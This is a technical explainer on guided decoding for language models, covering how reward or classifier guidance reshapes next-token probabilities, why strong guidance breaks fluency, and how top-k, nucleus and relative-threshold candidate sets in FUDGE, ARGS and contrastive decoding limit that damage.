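# Restricting candidate tokens and scheduling guidance to keep guided text fluent

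## How guidance changes the next token, and why strong guidance breaks sentences

Guided decoding is a family of methods for steering a language model's output without changing the model. At each step, a second, often much smaller model scores the possible next words for a wanted quality, such as positive sentiment, harmlessness or a given topic, and the decoding program shifts its choice towards the words that score well. These methods are attractive because developers don't have to retrain the large model and can target a different quality by swapping the scorer. When the guidance is strong, however, the text shows plenty of the wanted quality but stops making sense as English. Since about 2020, researchers have built safeguards against this, all of which act on the choice of the next word.

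### From probabilities to a chosen token

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The base model is the unmodified model, and p(v) is the probability it assigns to token v. In our two invented examples, the base model sees either "The painting hung in the middle" or "The painting was". After the first, it gives "of" 0.96, a full stop 0.03, "and" 0.009 and "wonderful" 0.001. After the second, it gives "old" 0.30, "large" 0.25, "dull" 0.25 and "beautiful" 0.20. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, but four are enough for the arithmetic.

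A decoding rule picks one token from such a list. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, here "of" and "old". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it picks "wonderful" after "middle" about once in a thousand draws. To adjust the draw, the program can divide the raw scores behind the probabilities by a temperature t. A t below 1 favours the likely tokens more strongly.

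Neither greedy decoding nor plain sampling suits open-ended writing. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) generated 5,000 passages with OpenAI's GPT-2 Large. Greedy decoding got stuck in a repeating loop in 73.66% of cases. Sampling from the whole vocabulary hardly ever looped, but its output was the hardest to understand. They blamed the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together come up too often.

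The usual remedy is to remove the least likely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Nucleus sampling, proposed by Holtzman and colleagues, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. With a total of 0.9, it keeps only "of" after "middle" but all four words after "was", whereas top-k with a fixed k keeps the same number in both cases. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) later gave a theoretical reason why removing these tokens works, showing that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a non-zero true probability.

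### The guided distribution

Guidance adds one more number per token, the guidance score r(v), which a reward model, value model or classifier gives to the text so far plus the candidate v. The guided distribution q is

q(v) ∝ p(v) · exp(w · r(v))

where w is the guidance weight and the sign ∝ means that the program divides by the total so that the probabilities sum to 1. At w = 0 the base model's distribution comes back. The effect is easiest to see in the odds between two tokens a and b:

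q(a)/q(b) = p(a)/p(b) · exp(w · (r(a) − r(b)))

Only differences in score matter, and they affect token probabilities exponentially. If a classifier gives one continuation a 0.9 chance of having the wanted quality and another a 0.045 chance, their log-probabilities differ by about 3.

There is a principled reason for this form. Suppose one looks for the q with the highest average score, minus a penalty β for moving away from the base model:

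maximise Σ q(v) r(v) − β Σ q(v) log(q(v)/p(v))

The second sum is the KL divergence of q from p. Setting the derivative with respect to each q(v) to zero gives r(v) − β(log(q(v)/p(v)) + 1) + λ = 0, where λ is the multiplier that keeps the probabilities summing to 1. Solving for q(v) gives p(v) · exp(r(v)/β) times a constant, which is the guided distribution with w = 1/β. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalised decoding, contains this derivation for whole responses. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the token-by-token version, where a token's ideal score is the expected reward of continuing from it. In that paper β multiplies the score, so it equals w, whereas β in *EXACT* equals 1/w.

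The optimality applies only to the trade-off between score and distance. If the scorer rewards "wonderful" for being positive and doesn't penalize broken sentences, a broken sentence containing "wonderful" becomes optimal when w is large enough.

*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, files methods of this kind under token-level guidance. Three of the best known are versions of the same formula:

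- Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, multiply p(v) by a classifier's probability that the finished text will have the wanted attribute. Here r(v) is the logarithm of that probability and w is 1. With an accurate classifier the result is, by Bayes' rule, the base model's own distribution over texts that have the attribute. Yang and Klein remark that a larger multiplier would be trivial to add, and decline to add one because it would depart from Bayes' rule.
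- Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, raise the class probability to a power ω greater than 1, so w is ω. They get the class probabilities cheaply, by comparing the next-token predictions of a small model under the wanted label and under its opposite, and then decode greedily with a penalty on repetition.
- Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, add w times a reward model's score to the base model's output for the token. One variant takes the highest sum; the other samples from the exponentiated sums at a temperature τ. If the output is a log-probability and τ is 1, this is the formula exactly. At their setting of 0.7 the division by τ also raises the effective weight by a factor of about 1.4.

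### The same guidance at two positions

Let a sentiment scorer give "wonderful" and "beautiful" 3, "dull" −1 and everything else 0.

| Text so far | Next token | Base probability | Score | Guided, w = 1 | Guided, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The painting hung in the middle | of | 0.96 | 0 | 94.2% | 10.5% |
| | . | 0.03 | 0 | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| | and | 0.009 | 0 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| | wonderful | 0.001 | 3 | 2.0% | 89.0% |
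| The painting was | old | 0.30 | 0 | 6.4% | under 0.1% |
| | large | 0.25 | 0 | 5.4% | under 0.1% |
| | dull | 0.25 | −1 | 2.0% | under 0.1% |
| | beautiful | 0.20 | 3 | 86.2% | over 99.9% |

After "middle", the base model's odds are 960 to 1 for "of" against "wonderful". Guidance multiplies the odds for "wonderful" by 20 at w = 1, by 403 at w = 2 and by 8,103 at w = 3, so somewhere past w = 2 "wonderful" becomes more likely than "of" and the sentence breaks. After "was", w = 1 is already enough to make "beautiful" the most likely word, and the sentence stays grammatical at any weight because all four words fit. Guidance is therefore useful where several words fit, but where grammar allows only one, it has no benefit and a large w does harm.

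No single weight is safe everywhere, even though under greedy decoding any w between about 0.14 and 2.29 would turn "old" into "beautiful" in the example and leave "of" alone. Scores differ from place to place, and a real vocabulary has many more tokens in the tail for a scorer to favour. With sampling, even the 2% chance of a break at w = 1 adds up. If 64 tokens in a 128-token reply sat at positions like the one after "middle", the chance of at least one break would be about 72%, against 6% without guidance. A break also affects the text that follows it. Holtzman and colleagues observed that unlikely tokens, once sampled, become context from which the model has difficulty getting back to ordinary text.

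*Air-Decoding* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls the sudden loss of fluency past a critical guidance strength "attribute collapse" and traces it to the same imbalance. In the paper's example, the text so far is "The painting". A model tuned on positive text gives "good" a probability of 0.1 and "of" 0.03, while one tuned on negative text gives them 0.01 and 0.05. The class probability of "good" is then 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01) = 0.909, and that of "of" is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.05) = 0.375, much lower even though "of" expresses no sentiment. Raising the ratio between the two to the power 5 favours "good" by about 84 to 1, enough to cancel a strong preference of the base model for the grammatical word.

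The share of positions in a text that resemble the one after "middle" varies, but it can be large. The usual measure of how settled a position is is entropy, −Σ p(v) log p(v), which is low when one token holds nearly all the probability. It is 0.19 after "middle" and 1.38 after "was". Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, computed it for over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, produced on competition mathematics. About half the tokens (50.64%) had entropy below 0.01, and only 20% exceeded 0.672. The low-entropy tokens tended to finish words, code and formulas, while the high-entropy ones were words like "however", "because" and "suppose". Wang and colleagues then varied the temperature for the two groups separately. Raising it at high-entropy tokens gave far better results than raising it at the rest, where it could produce nonsense. The experiment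 changed temperature rather than guidance, and mathematical working is full of fixed notation that a story would lack, but it shows the same asymmetry, in which disturbing settled tokens damages the text far more than disturbing uncertain ones.

Scorers may also provide little useful guidance at many steps. In *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined a 4-million-parameter supervisor that accepts or rejects each proposed token. They found that its entropy was often close to the maximum for a two-way choice, so its decisions were close to coin tosses. The researchers regard guidance on words such as "the" and "of" as wasted effort.

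Low entropy shows that the base model is confident in its next token, but grammar is only one possible reason for that confidence. The model can be equally confident when it is producing a slur or a harmful instruction, and guidance should intervene in those cases.

### Where the four safeguards act

With a subscript t for the step, the formula has room for all four safeguards at once:

q_t(v) ∝ p_t(v) · exp(g_t · w_t · r̃_t(v)) for v in C_t, and 0 for every other token

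In the order in which a decoding program would normally meet them:

1. The gate g_t is 1 or 0 and decides whether guidance applies at this step at all. At 0 the base model's choice stands, and a gate that looks only at the base model can also spare the cost of the scorer. The share of tokens with the gate at 1 is the steering ratio.
2. The candidate set C_t limits which tokens the program may choose. Leave "wonderful" out of it and no score, however high, can bring the word back.
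3. A cap or rescaling turns the raw score r into r̃, so that a single extreme score cannot outweigh the base model's odds.
4. A schedule lets the weight w_t change along the text, partly because scores are less reliable while most of the text is still unwritten.

Of the four methods, only the candidate set can forbid a token outright. The cap and the schedule change how much the scores count, and they stop protecting the text once w_t · r̃_t(v) is large enough. The gate protects the text only at steps where it turns guidance off, and there the protection is complete.

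### Measuring fluency and distance

Perplexity is the most common measure of fluency. A reference language model reads the finished text of n tokens, and the perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p_ref(x_i | x_1 … x_{i−1}))

A perplexity of 12 means that the text was on average as surprising as a choice among 12 equally likely tokens. Papers usually treat lower as better, but the measure's main weakness is that repetitive text also scores low, because it is very predictable. In tests by Holtzman and colleagues, human text had a perplexity of 12.38, while greedily decoded text, which contained loops, had 1.50. They argue that the target should be the human value, not the minimum. Good but unusual writing can score high. When Yang and Klein scored completions of Shakespeare's couplets, Shakespeare's own lines had a perplexity of 333.8 and those of the unguided GPT-2 Medium had 44.3. Averaging also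 hides isolated errors, especially in longer texts. Replacing "of" with "wonderful" once, with all else equal, raises the perplexity of a 20-token text by about 41%, but that of a 128-token text by less than 6%.

The coherence score in ARGS comes from Su, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*. SimCSE, a sentence-embedding model, converts the prompt and the continuation into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. It measures whether the continuation stays on the subject, not whether it reads well. With a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, Su and colleagues measured 0.587 for greedy text that consisted largely of loops, which is higher than the 0.577 for varied, readable text from nucleus sampling. Human text scored 0.644. Su and Collier (2022), in *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation*,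 instead define coherence as the average log-probability of the continuation under a reference model. This is perplexity on another scale, and they note that greedy and beam search (a search for high-probability continuations) score high on it because their output is repetitive. Coherence figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the definition is the same.

Diversity detects text that loops. It is the product of three fractions, which are the number of distinct sequences divided by the total number for sequences of two, three and four tokens. The greedy text of Su and colleagues repeated 69%, 65% and 62% of its sequences, which gives 0.31 × 0.35 × 0.38, or about 0.04, while human text scored 0.95. But a random string of words scores close to 1, so diversity can reveal text that keeps repeating a few words but not text that has become a jumble of different ones.

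KL divergence, Σ q(v) log(q(v)/p(v)), measures how far guidance has moved the distribution q from the base model's distribution p, and it can be computed before the text is finished. It is 0 when q equals p. After "middle" it rises with the damage to the sentence, from 0.04 at w = 1 to 5.8 at w = 3. But a large divergence can be harmless. Guidance at w = 1 after "was" gives a divergence of 1.03, and every possible sentence is sound. A weight of 1.9 after "middle" gives almost the same divergence, 1.05, but "wonderful" breaks the sentence in nearly a quarter of cases.

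## Guiding only the k most likely tokens: FUDGE and ARGS

The simplest candidate set is the top-k set, the k most likely tokens under the base model. FUDGE keeps 200 tokens, and ARGS keeps 10 in its main experiments. Yang and Klein limited the set to save computation, and Khanov and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest reward on their validation data, so neither number comes from a study of fluency. The limit helps keep the text fluent, but less than one might expect, especially when the guidance weight is large.

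### One step of FUDGE

Take "The painting was" again, with positive sentiment as the wanted attribute.

1. The base model computes its next-token probabilities, and the program keeps the 200 highest.
2. The program appends each of the 200 tokens to the text in turn, and a classifier estimates the probability that the finished text will be positive.
3. The program multiplies each token's base probability by the classifier's estimate.
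4. It divides the products by their sum, so that they are probabilities again, and draws the next token.

Suppose the classifier's estimates are 0.4 for "old", 0.5 for "large", 0.05 for "dull" and 0.95 for "beautiful". The products are 0.12, 0.125, 0.0125 and 0.19. After the division, "beautiful" rises from 20% to 42% and "dull" drops from 25% to 3%.

The classifier has to judge unfinished texts, so Yang and Klein train it on every prefix of each labelled text and give each prefix the label of the whole. If a review is positive, then "This", "This movie" and "This movie is" all count as positive examples. The classifier therefore learns to predict how a text will probably turn out, which lets FUDGE prepare for a word several tokens ahead. In one of the paper's examples, a line of verse has to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. FUDGE could have written "clear" after seven syllables,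 but it wrote "pretty" first so that "clear" fell on the tenth.

With the weight at 1, this guidance is usually gentle. The classifier's estimates can't exceed 1, so a token gains only relative to tokens with lower estimates. After "The painting hung in the middle", estimates of 0.95 for "wonderful" and 0.5 for everything else would raise the probability of "wonderful" from 0.1% to only 0.19%. The sentence risks becoming ungrammatical only when the classifier's estimate for the grammatical word is near zero, which can easily happen if the wanted attribute is strict, such as a rhyme.

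### Couplets and topics

Yang and Klein first tested FUDGE on completing couplets, a task with strict requirements. They gave GPT-2 Medium the first line of the couplet that closes each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. The second line had to be in iambic pentameter, rhyme with the first and end a sentence, as judged by a rule-based checker. They trained one classifier for each requirement on 10 million texts generated by GPT-2 Medium, which contained almost no correct couplets, and added up the three classifiers' log-probabilities at each step.

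FUDGE met all three requirements in 44% of cases, compared with 21% for a version of the base model fine-tuned for the task. The base model itself never met all three, and neither did PPLM, an older method that steers by changing the model's internal activations. But FUDGE's average perplexity was higher than the base model's (70.9 against 44.3), and a separate grammar model's average estimate of the probability that a line was grammatical was lower (0.44 against 0.52). Some of the rise in perplexity probably comes from the move to verse rather than from bad English. When Yang and Klein measured perplexity with a reference model tuned on Shakespearean language, FUDGE's was 32% above the base model's (96.2 against 72.9), compared with 60% on the ordinary measure.

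In the second test, which was to keep to a topic such as space or politics, guidance did much less damage to the text. Each of the 420 outputs was 80 tokens long, and success was measured as the average number of distinct words per output that appeared on a list of topic-related words not used by FUDGE. Guidance raised this average from 0.22 to 0.59, while perplexity rose only from 37.1 to 40.7. Crowd workers who compared the two sets of outputs rated FUDGE's slightly more fluent, at 4.30 out of 5 against 4.11.

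The topic test also has a strength setting, λ. Yang and Klein interpret it as the number of topic words that should appear, but it multiplies the average log-probability of the listed words, so it has the same effect as the guidance weight w. They varied λ and the number of candidates separately:

| Candidates | λ | Success | Grammar | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 48.9 |
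| 200 | 4 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 40.7 |
| 400 | 4 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 49.4 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 38.6 |
| 200 | 8 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 56.5 |

More candidates bring slightly more success, as expected if some useful topic words rank below the hundredth place. Perplexity is lowest at 200 candidates and about equally worse on both sides. Variation between runs is a more likely explanation than the limit itself, which has no obvious way of producing that pattern. At 400 candidates, the spread in perplexity across outputs (56.9) was larger than the average. The strength setting has a clearer effect. Doubling λ from 4 to 8 with the limit still at 200 raised perplexity by 39%, so a limit of that size doesn't keep the text fluent under stronger guidance. A much smaller limit might, but the ablation didn't test any below 100.

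Yang and Klein acknowledge that FUDGE can't guarantee the wanted attribute, partly because the classifier only estimates it and partly because FUDGE considers only the 200 most likely tokens. If every word that would complete a rhyme ranks below the top 200, FUDGE can't write the rhyme. Most of its failed couplets either didn't rhyme or didn't end the sentence at the tenth syllable. But the ablation covered only the topic test, so we don't know how many of those failures the limit caused.

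### Why the cut has to come before the guidance

FUDGE cuts the list of candidate tokens twice. According to Yang and Klein's notes to their code, the program keeps the base model's 200 most likely tokens, adds the classifier's scores, and then cuts the list again. For the couplet and topic tasks, the second cut keeps the ten tokens with the highest combined scores. For the third task, making translations more formal, it keeps only the highest-scoring token.

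A limit of ten sounds like much better protection than a limit of 200, but the second cut does almost nothing for fluency. The example after "The painting hung in the middle" shows why. The guidance weight is 3 and each cut keeps three tokens:

| Token | Base model | Guided, no cut | Cut, then guide | Guide, then cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| of | 96.0% | 10.5% | 96.1% | 10.6% |
| . | 3.0% | 0.3% | 3.0% | 0.3% |
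| and | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0 |
| wonderful | 0.1% | 89.0% | 0 | 89.1% |

Both cuts preserve the relative odds of the remaining tokens, but they rank tokens differently when choosing which to keep. An early cut ranks by p(v), so it removes "wonderful", the least likely token under the base model. A late cut ranks by p(v) · exp(w · r(v)), so it keeps "wonderful", which guidance has raised to the top, and removes the harmless "and". A late cut to a single token would be worse, because it would choose "wonderful" every time.

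Restricting the candidates after guidance has been applied does little to keep text fluent, as one baseline in the topic test shows. It adds a fixed bonus to the logit (the raw score behind the probability) of every word on the topic list, then samples from the top ten. On a trial topic, Yang and Klein found that raising the bonus from 4 to 8 cut the number of distinct three-word sequences from 86% of the word count to 12%, because the model kept repeating the listed words. Perplexity fell from 34.7 to 14.5, so by that measure the text was more fluent. They ran the main test with a bonus of 4, where workers still rated the baseline's fluency at only 2.50, against 4.21 for FUDGE.

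*DExperts* (2021), a method that steers with two extra models, makes only the early cut. It sets the logits of all tokens outside the base model's top-k set or nucleus to minus infinity:

z′(v) = z(v) if v is in the set, and −∞ otherwise

It then adds α(z⁺(v) − z⁻(v)), where z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of an "expert" and an "anti-expert" model, and samples from the remaining tokens. If the base model's list excludes a token, no finite difference between the two models' logits and no value of α can bring it back.

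Temperature is less of a problem for top-k. It divides all the logits by the same positive number, which doesn't change their order, so the top-k set is the same whether temperature comes before or after the cut. A nucleus, in contrast, depends on the probabilities themselves. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) reports that the widely used libraries HuggingFace, vLLM and SGLang apply temperature first. In its measurements, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 in that order expanded the median nucleus from 2 tokens to about 90,000. A guided decoder that uses a nucleus as its candidate set therefore has to apply temperature after the cut as well.

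### One step of ARGS

At each step, ARGS restricts the candidates only once, before scoring them, by keeping the k most likely tokens under the base model. It appends each one to the text, scores the result with the reward model, and adds w times that score to the base model's output for the token. ARGS-greedy then takes the token with the highest sum, while ARGS-stochastic samples among the k. Both add the chosen token to the text and repeat the process.

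Khanov and colleagues illustrate this with the text "Hacking a bank account". The base model's three highest-scoring next tokens are "requires" (0.75), "is" (0.63) and "can" (0.51), and the reward model scores them 0.32, 0.78 and 0.54. Their combined scores are 1.39, 2.19 and 1.59, which corresponds to w = 2, and every other token gets a score of minus infinity. Without guidance, the text continues with the start of an explanation of how to get into the account. With guidance, the next word is "is", and the rest of the sentence describes hacking as illegal and unethical.

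The base scores in the illustration add up to more than 1, so they can't be probabilities. The published code for *Alignment as Reward-Guided Search* uses the base model's logits. A logit equals the log-probability plus a constant shared by every token at that step. The constant cancels when the program compares or normalises the scores, so the result is the same as with log-probabilities.

The reward model has to read k different texts at every step, and this makes k expensive. If T_LM and T_r are the times that the two models need, a step on a text of t tokens takes

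T(t) = T_LM(t) + k · T_r(t + 1)

Both models can reuse their earlier computation on the text, so the total computation for a text of m tokens grows as k · m², compared with m² for ordinary decoding. With Meta's OPT-2.7b as the base model and k = 10, Khanov and colleagues found that generation took 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding and earned 6.8% more reward. The reward models in those experiments were much smaller than the base model, with 125 or 350 million parameters. In the main experiments the reward model was as large as the base model, so scoring ten candidates took roughly ten times as much computation as producing them. Scoring the candidates in parallel takes less time but the same amount of computation. FUDGE can score 200 candidates because its classifiers are tiny.

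*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* criticizes both this overhead and the scores themselves. Reward models are usually trained on complete texts, so their scores for partial texts may lead to poor token choices. This criticism applies to ARGS, whose reward model is trained on pairs of complete responses but has to score partial ones. FUDGE avoids the problem because its classifier is trained on prefixes.

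### What ARGS gains, and what happens to coherence

The main tests used HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which crowd workers marked the more helpful and harmless of two responses. Khanov and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-7B on the preferred responses and trained the reward model on the pairs. The reward model scored the preferred response higher in 74.58% of validation pairs. Generated responses were at most 128 tokens long.

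The first experiment varied the weight w. As w increased, average reward rose to a peak and then declined, even though the same reward model both guided and scored the text. The paper's explanation is that a high weight favours tokens with an immediate reward at the expense of the response as a whole. At w = 0.5 and w = 1, the coherence score stayed close to that of greedy decoding, but it fell at larger weights. Considering 40 candidates instead of 10 made only a slight difference.

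For the remaining comparisons they used w = 1.5 and k = 10, and for ARGS-stochastic a temperature of 0.7. The complete results, with and without the fine-tuning, are these:

| Decoding | Reward, original | Reward, fine-tuned | Coherence, original | Coherence, fine-tuned | Diversity, original | Diversity, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 3.981 | 5.732 | 0.426 | 0.544 | 0.567 | 0.619 |
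| Top-k | 3.757 | 5.476 | 0.463 | 0.551 | 0.679 | 0.783 |
| Nucleus | 3.313 | 5.117 | 0.455 | 0.542 | 0.743 | 0.813 |
| Contrastive search | 3.823 | 5.245 | 0.352 | 0.470 | 0.668 | 0.824 |
| ARGS-greedy | 5.026 | 6.872 | 0.456 | 0.526 | 0.611 | 0.670 |
| ARGS-stochastic | 4.787 | 6.558 | 0.463 | 0.525 | 0.700 | 0.772 |

The paper's headline figure is a 19.56% improvement in reward over greedy decoding, while the table's figures for the fine-tuned model give 19.9%. Neither percentage means much, because the reward model's training fixes only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score would reduce the same improvement to about 1%. The difference of 1.14 is more informative. Under the formula used in training, it corresponds to a prediction that people would prefer the higher-scoring response about 76% of the time.

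On the fine-tuned model, coherence fell slightly, from 0.544 to 0.526. Without fine-tuning, it rose from 0.426 to 0.456. But the coherence score measures only whether a response stays on the subject, which it can do even with a word out of place. Khanov and colleagues report neither perplexity nor a human rating of fluency, so their results don't show directly how often ARGS produces a broken sentence.

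GPT-4 compared responses to 300 prompts and scored ARGS-greedy at least as high as greedy decoding in 64.33% of cases, contrastive search in 62%, nucleus sampling in 55.33% and top-k sampling in 54.33%. These figures count ties in favour of ARGS, and with 300 prompts the last two are within two standard errors of 50%, so the evidence that ARGS beats ordinary sampling is weak. GPT-4's instructions listed harmlessness, helpfulness and level of detail as criteria, but not fluency.

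Limiting the candidate tokens doesn't necessarily prevent repetition, as an example in the ARGS paper shows. When asked about winter gloves, the base model with greedy decoding replied that it didn't understand the question. ARGS-greedy recommended leather gloves, then wrote seven consecutive sentences beginning "They are also", several of which repeated that the gloves were durable or warm. Each sentence was grammatical, and each word was among the base model's ten most likely candidates. Once a text starts repeating itself, the base model usually assigns the repeated words a high probability, so they remain in the top-k set.

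ARGS also did well against methods that train the model itself. On a second dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, with OPT-1.3b as the base model and w = 2, its average reward was 5.98, compared with 5.88 for PPO (reinforcement learning against the reward model) and 5.65 for DPO (training directly on the preference pairs). It also had the best diversity and the best coherence, 0.390 compared with 0.264 for PPO and 0.372 for DPO. GPT-4 rated its responses at least as high as PPO's in 72.33% of cases. But its diversity was only 0.322, about half of what ARGS-greedy reached on HH-RLHF, so these responses must have been very repetitive.

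### No single k suits every position

Fluency has since become an explicit reason for the limit. *SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) steers a model towards its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives it. The method reranks only the base model's top k tokens, both to preserve the model's fluency and to save computation. Its reward model needs just one vector product per token, so speed is a weaker reason for a small k than in ARGS. As in the earlier methods, k does not change with the context.

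After "The painting hung in the middle", "wonderful" is the fourth most likely token, so any k of 4 or more admits it. ARGS-greedy prefers a token b to a token a as soon as

w > (log p(a) − log p(b)) / (r(b) − r(a))

"Wonderful" overtakes "of" when w exceeds log(960)/3, or about 2.3. Every token with a higher score than its rival has a finite threshold like this, so with a large enough w, greedy decoding picks the highest-scored of the k tokens, however improbable it is. Sampling can pick an improbable token at a lower w. At w = 1.5, ARGS-greedy would still write "of", but ARGS-stochastic at its temperature of 0.7 would draw "wonderful" about 3.3% of the time.

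A token can be among the top k and still be very unlikely. The k-th token's probability can't exceed 1/k, because it is the least likely of k tokens whose probabilities sum to at most 1, but it can be far lower. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* also criticises top-k for keeping all k tokens even when the model is close to certain. Such near-certainty is common; in the mathematical texts that Wang and colleagues analysed, about half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01. At such a position the top token has a probability of at least 99.87%, so with k = 10 the other nine candidates share at most 0.13%. If the scorer gives one of them a high enough score, the top-k limit won't prevent it from being chosen.

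Khanov and colleagues found only a slight difference between 10 and 40 candidates, probably because their moderate weight already protected the text. At w = 1.5, the reward model would have to score "wonderful" 4.6 points above "of" to overcome odds of 960 to 1, and the average reward on HH-RLHF rose by only 1.14. Scores for single tokens may vary more than the averages do, but a gap of 4.6 is unlikely to be common. Most of the 30 extra candidates would be too improbable to win, and so would many of the first ten. The comparison doesn't show what would happen with a k of 3 or 4, where the limit itself would begin to matter.

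Lowering k to 3 would exclude "wonderful" and keep the sentence about the middle fluent at any guidance weight. But after "The painting was", the same limit keeps "old", "large" and "dull" and excludes "beautiful", the only positive word of the four, even though it fits well and has a probability of 20%. Guidance can then do little more than avoid "dull". No fixed k works for both positions, because the first needs a k of at most 3 and the second a k of at least 4. The conflict is larger with a real vocabulary. Almost nothing but "of" fits after "in the middle", while hundreds of names fit after "Her name was", and a limit of ten excludes nearly all of them.

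People do choose words that such limits rule out. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) uses the term "excluded region" for the tokens that a decoding rule can never produce, and measures how often the next token in human text falls inside it. With top-k, this happens whenever the writer picks a word that the base model ranks below k-th place. In guided decoding, the limit can do more harm than making the vocabulary duller. If "is" had not been among the top three tokens after "Hacking a bank account", ARGS would have had to choose between continuations that the reward model scored lower, and no increase in w would have brought "is" back. A small k is therefore riskiest where the base model is confidently wrong, because the word that guidance should promote may be far down its ranking.

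## Candidate sets that shrink when the base model is confident

No fixed k suited both example sentences. Two other rules let the base model's own probabilities decide how many tokens stay. One is the nucleus, with a chosen total probability P. The other is the relative threshold, which keeps every token that has at least a fixed fraction θ of the top token's probability:

C = { v : p(v) ≥ θ · max p }

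Papers write α or β for θ, usually set it to 0.1, and often call the rule the "adaptive plausibility constraint". A token stays if its logit is within ln(1/θ) of the highest one, and for θ = 0.1 that margin is 2.30. Applying the rule takes very little compute because the program doesn't have to sort the vocabulary or sum probabilities.

With P = 0.9 and θ = 0.1, the two rules agree on both examples:

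| Text so far | Cutoff at θ = 0.1 | Relative threshold keeps | Nucleus of 0.9 keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The painting hung in the middle | 0.096 | of | of |
| The painting was | 0.03 | old, large, dull, beautiful | old, large, dull, beautiful |

After "middle", the candidate list now contains only one token, which gets 100% of the probability whatever its score. At w = 3, "wonderful" had an 89% chance under unrestricted guidance and now has none. Nothing changes after "was".

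The settings don't need to be exact. Any θ from just above 0.031 up to 0.667 gives the same two sets, as does any P from just above 0.80 up to 0.96.

A threshold of 0.1 always leaves a single token once the top probability passes 1/(1 + 0.1), or 90.9%, because too little probability remains for any other token to reach the cutoff. The nucleus shrinks to one token at 90%. About half the positions in the mathematical texts of Wang and colleagues had top probabilities far above these levels, so either rule would turn guidance off there without a gate. A decoder could skip the reward model at those steps, which would save much of the computation that ARGS requires. But when the top token has only 2%, a threshold of 0.1 can admit nearly 500 candidates, too many for a large reward model to score one by one, so a practical decoder might also need an upper limit on k.

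### Where the two rules disagree

The nucleus and the relative threshold can give very different sets when the probabilities have a long, flat tail. Suppose the top token has 85% and 1,500 others have 0.01% each. The nucleus needs another 5% to reach 90%, so it admits 500 of the unlikely tokens, while the relative threshold keeps only the top one. The 500 extra tokens are a small problem in ordinary sampling, where together they come up about once in 18 draws, but a larger one in guided decoding, because a strong score can lift any of them to the top.

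Now suppose the top token has 5% and 250 others have 0.38% each. The base model is undecided, and the nucleus sensibly keeps 225 tokens. The relative threshold's cutoff is 0.5%, just above the probability of each of the other 250, so it keeps only the top token. Guidance then has no effect at this position, although it could safely have had a large one.

Like the nucleus, the relative threshold has to be applied before any temperature scaling. Dividing the logits by t raises the ratio between two probabilities to the power 1/t, so at t = 2 a threshold of 0.1 would let through tokens that originally had only 1% of the top token's probability.

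### Why contrastive decoding needs the threshold

The relative threshold became popular through contrastive decoding, a method that steers a large language model by means of a small one. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, call the large model the expert and the small one the amateur. Small models loop and drift off the subject more often than large ones, so the method looks for tokens that the expert likes much better than the amateur does. Each token's score is

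log p_expert(v) − log p_amateur(v)

This is the guided distribution again, with the expert as the base model, −log p_amateur(v) as the guidance score and w = 1. The program then looks for the text with the highest total score, using beam search with a width of five.

Used alone, this score leads to two kinds of error. Li and colleagues call the first a false positive, an implausible token with a high score. In their example, "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 in a billion under the expert and 8 in 100 trillion under the amateur. Both probabilities were negligible, but the expert's was nearly 40,000 times the amateur's, which gave "NetMessage" the highest score of any token. The right continuation, "1961", had a probability of about 0.1 under the expert, so it passes a threshold of 0.1 times the top token's probability, which can't exceed 1. "NetMessage" falls far below that threshold.

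A false negative is a correct token with a low score. The tokenizer splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn", and after "unic" both models gave "orn" a probability of about 0.99. The difference is only 0.0006, so "orn" would score below many bad continuations. The threshold solves this by leaving "orn" as the only candidate. The same problem occurs in sentiment guidance with "of" after "middle".

An ablation shows how much contrastive decoding depends on the restriction. The expert was GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion parameters, the amateur was GPT-2 small, and each text continued the first 32 words of a Wikipedia article. MAUVE measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human texts, with higher values being better:

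| Version | Diversity | MAUVE | Coherence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with the threshold | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 17.77 |
| Sampling with the threshold | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 18.48 |
| Search without the threshold | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 200,000 |

Without the threshold, the output was incoherent despite its perfect diversity. It failed so completely because a search for the highest score finds a false positive at nearly every step if one is available. But the ablation compares the threshold only with no restriction, so it doesn't show whether the relative threshold protects the text better than a top-k set or a nucleus, either of which would also have removed "NetMessage".

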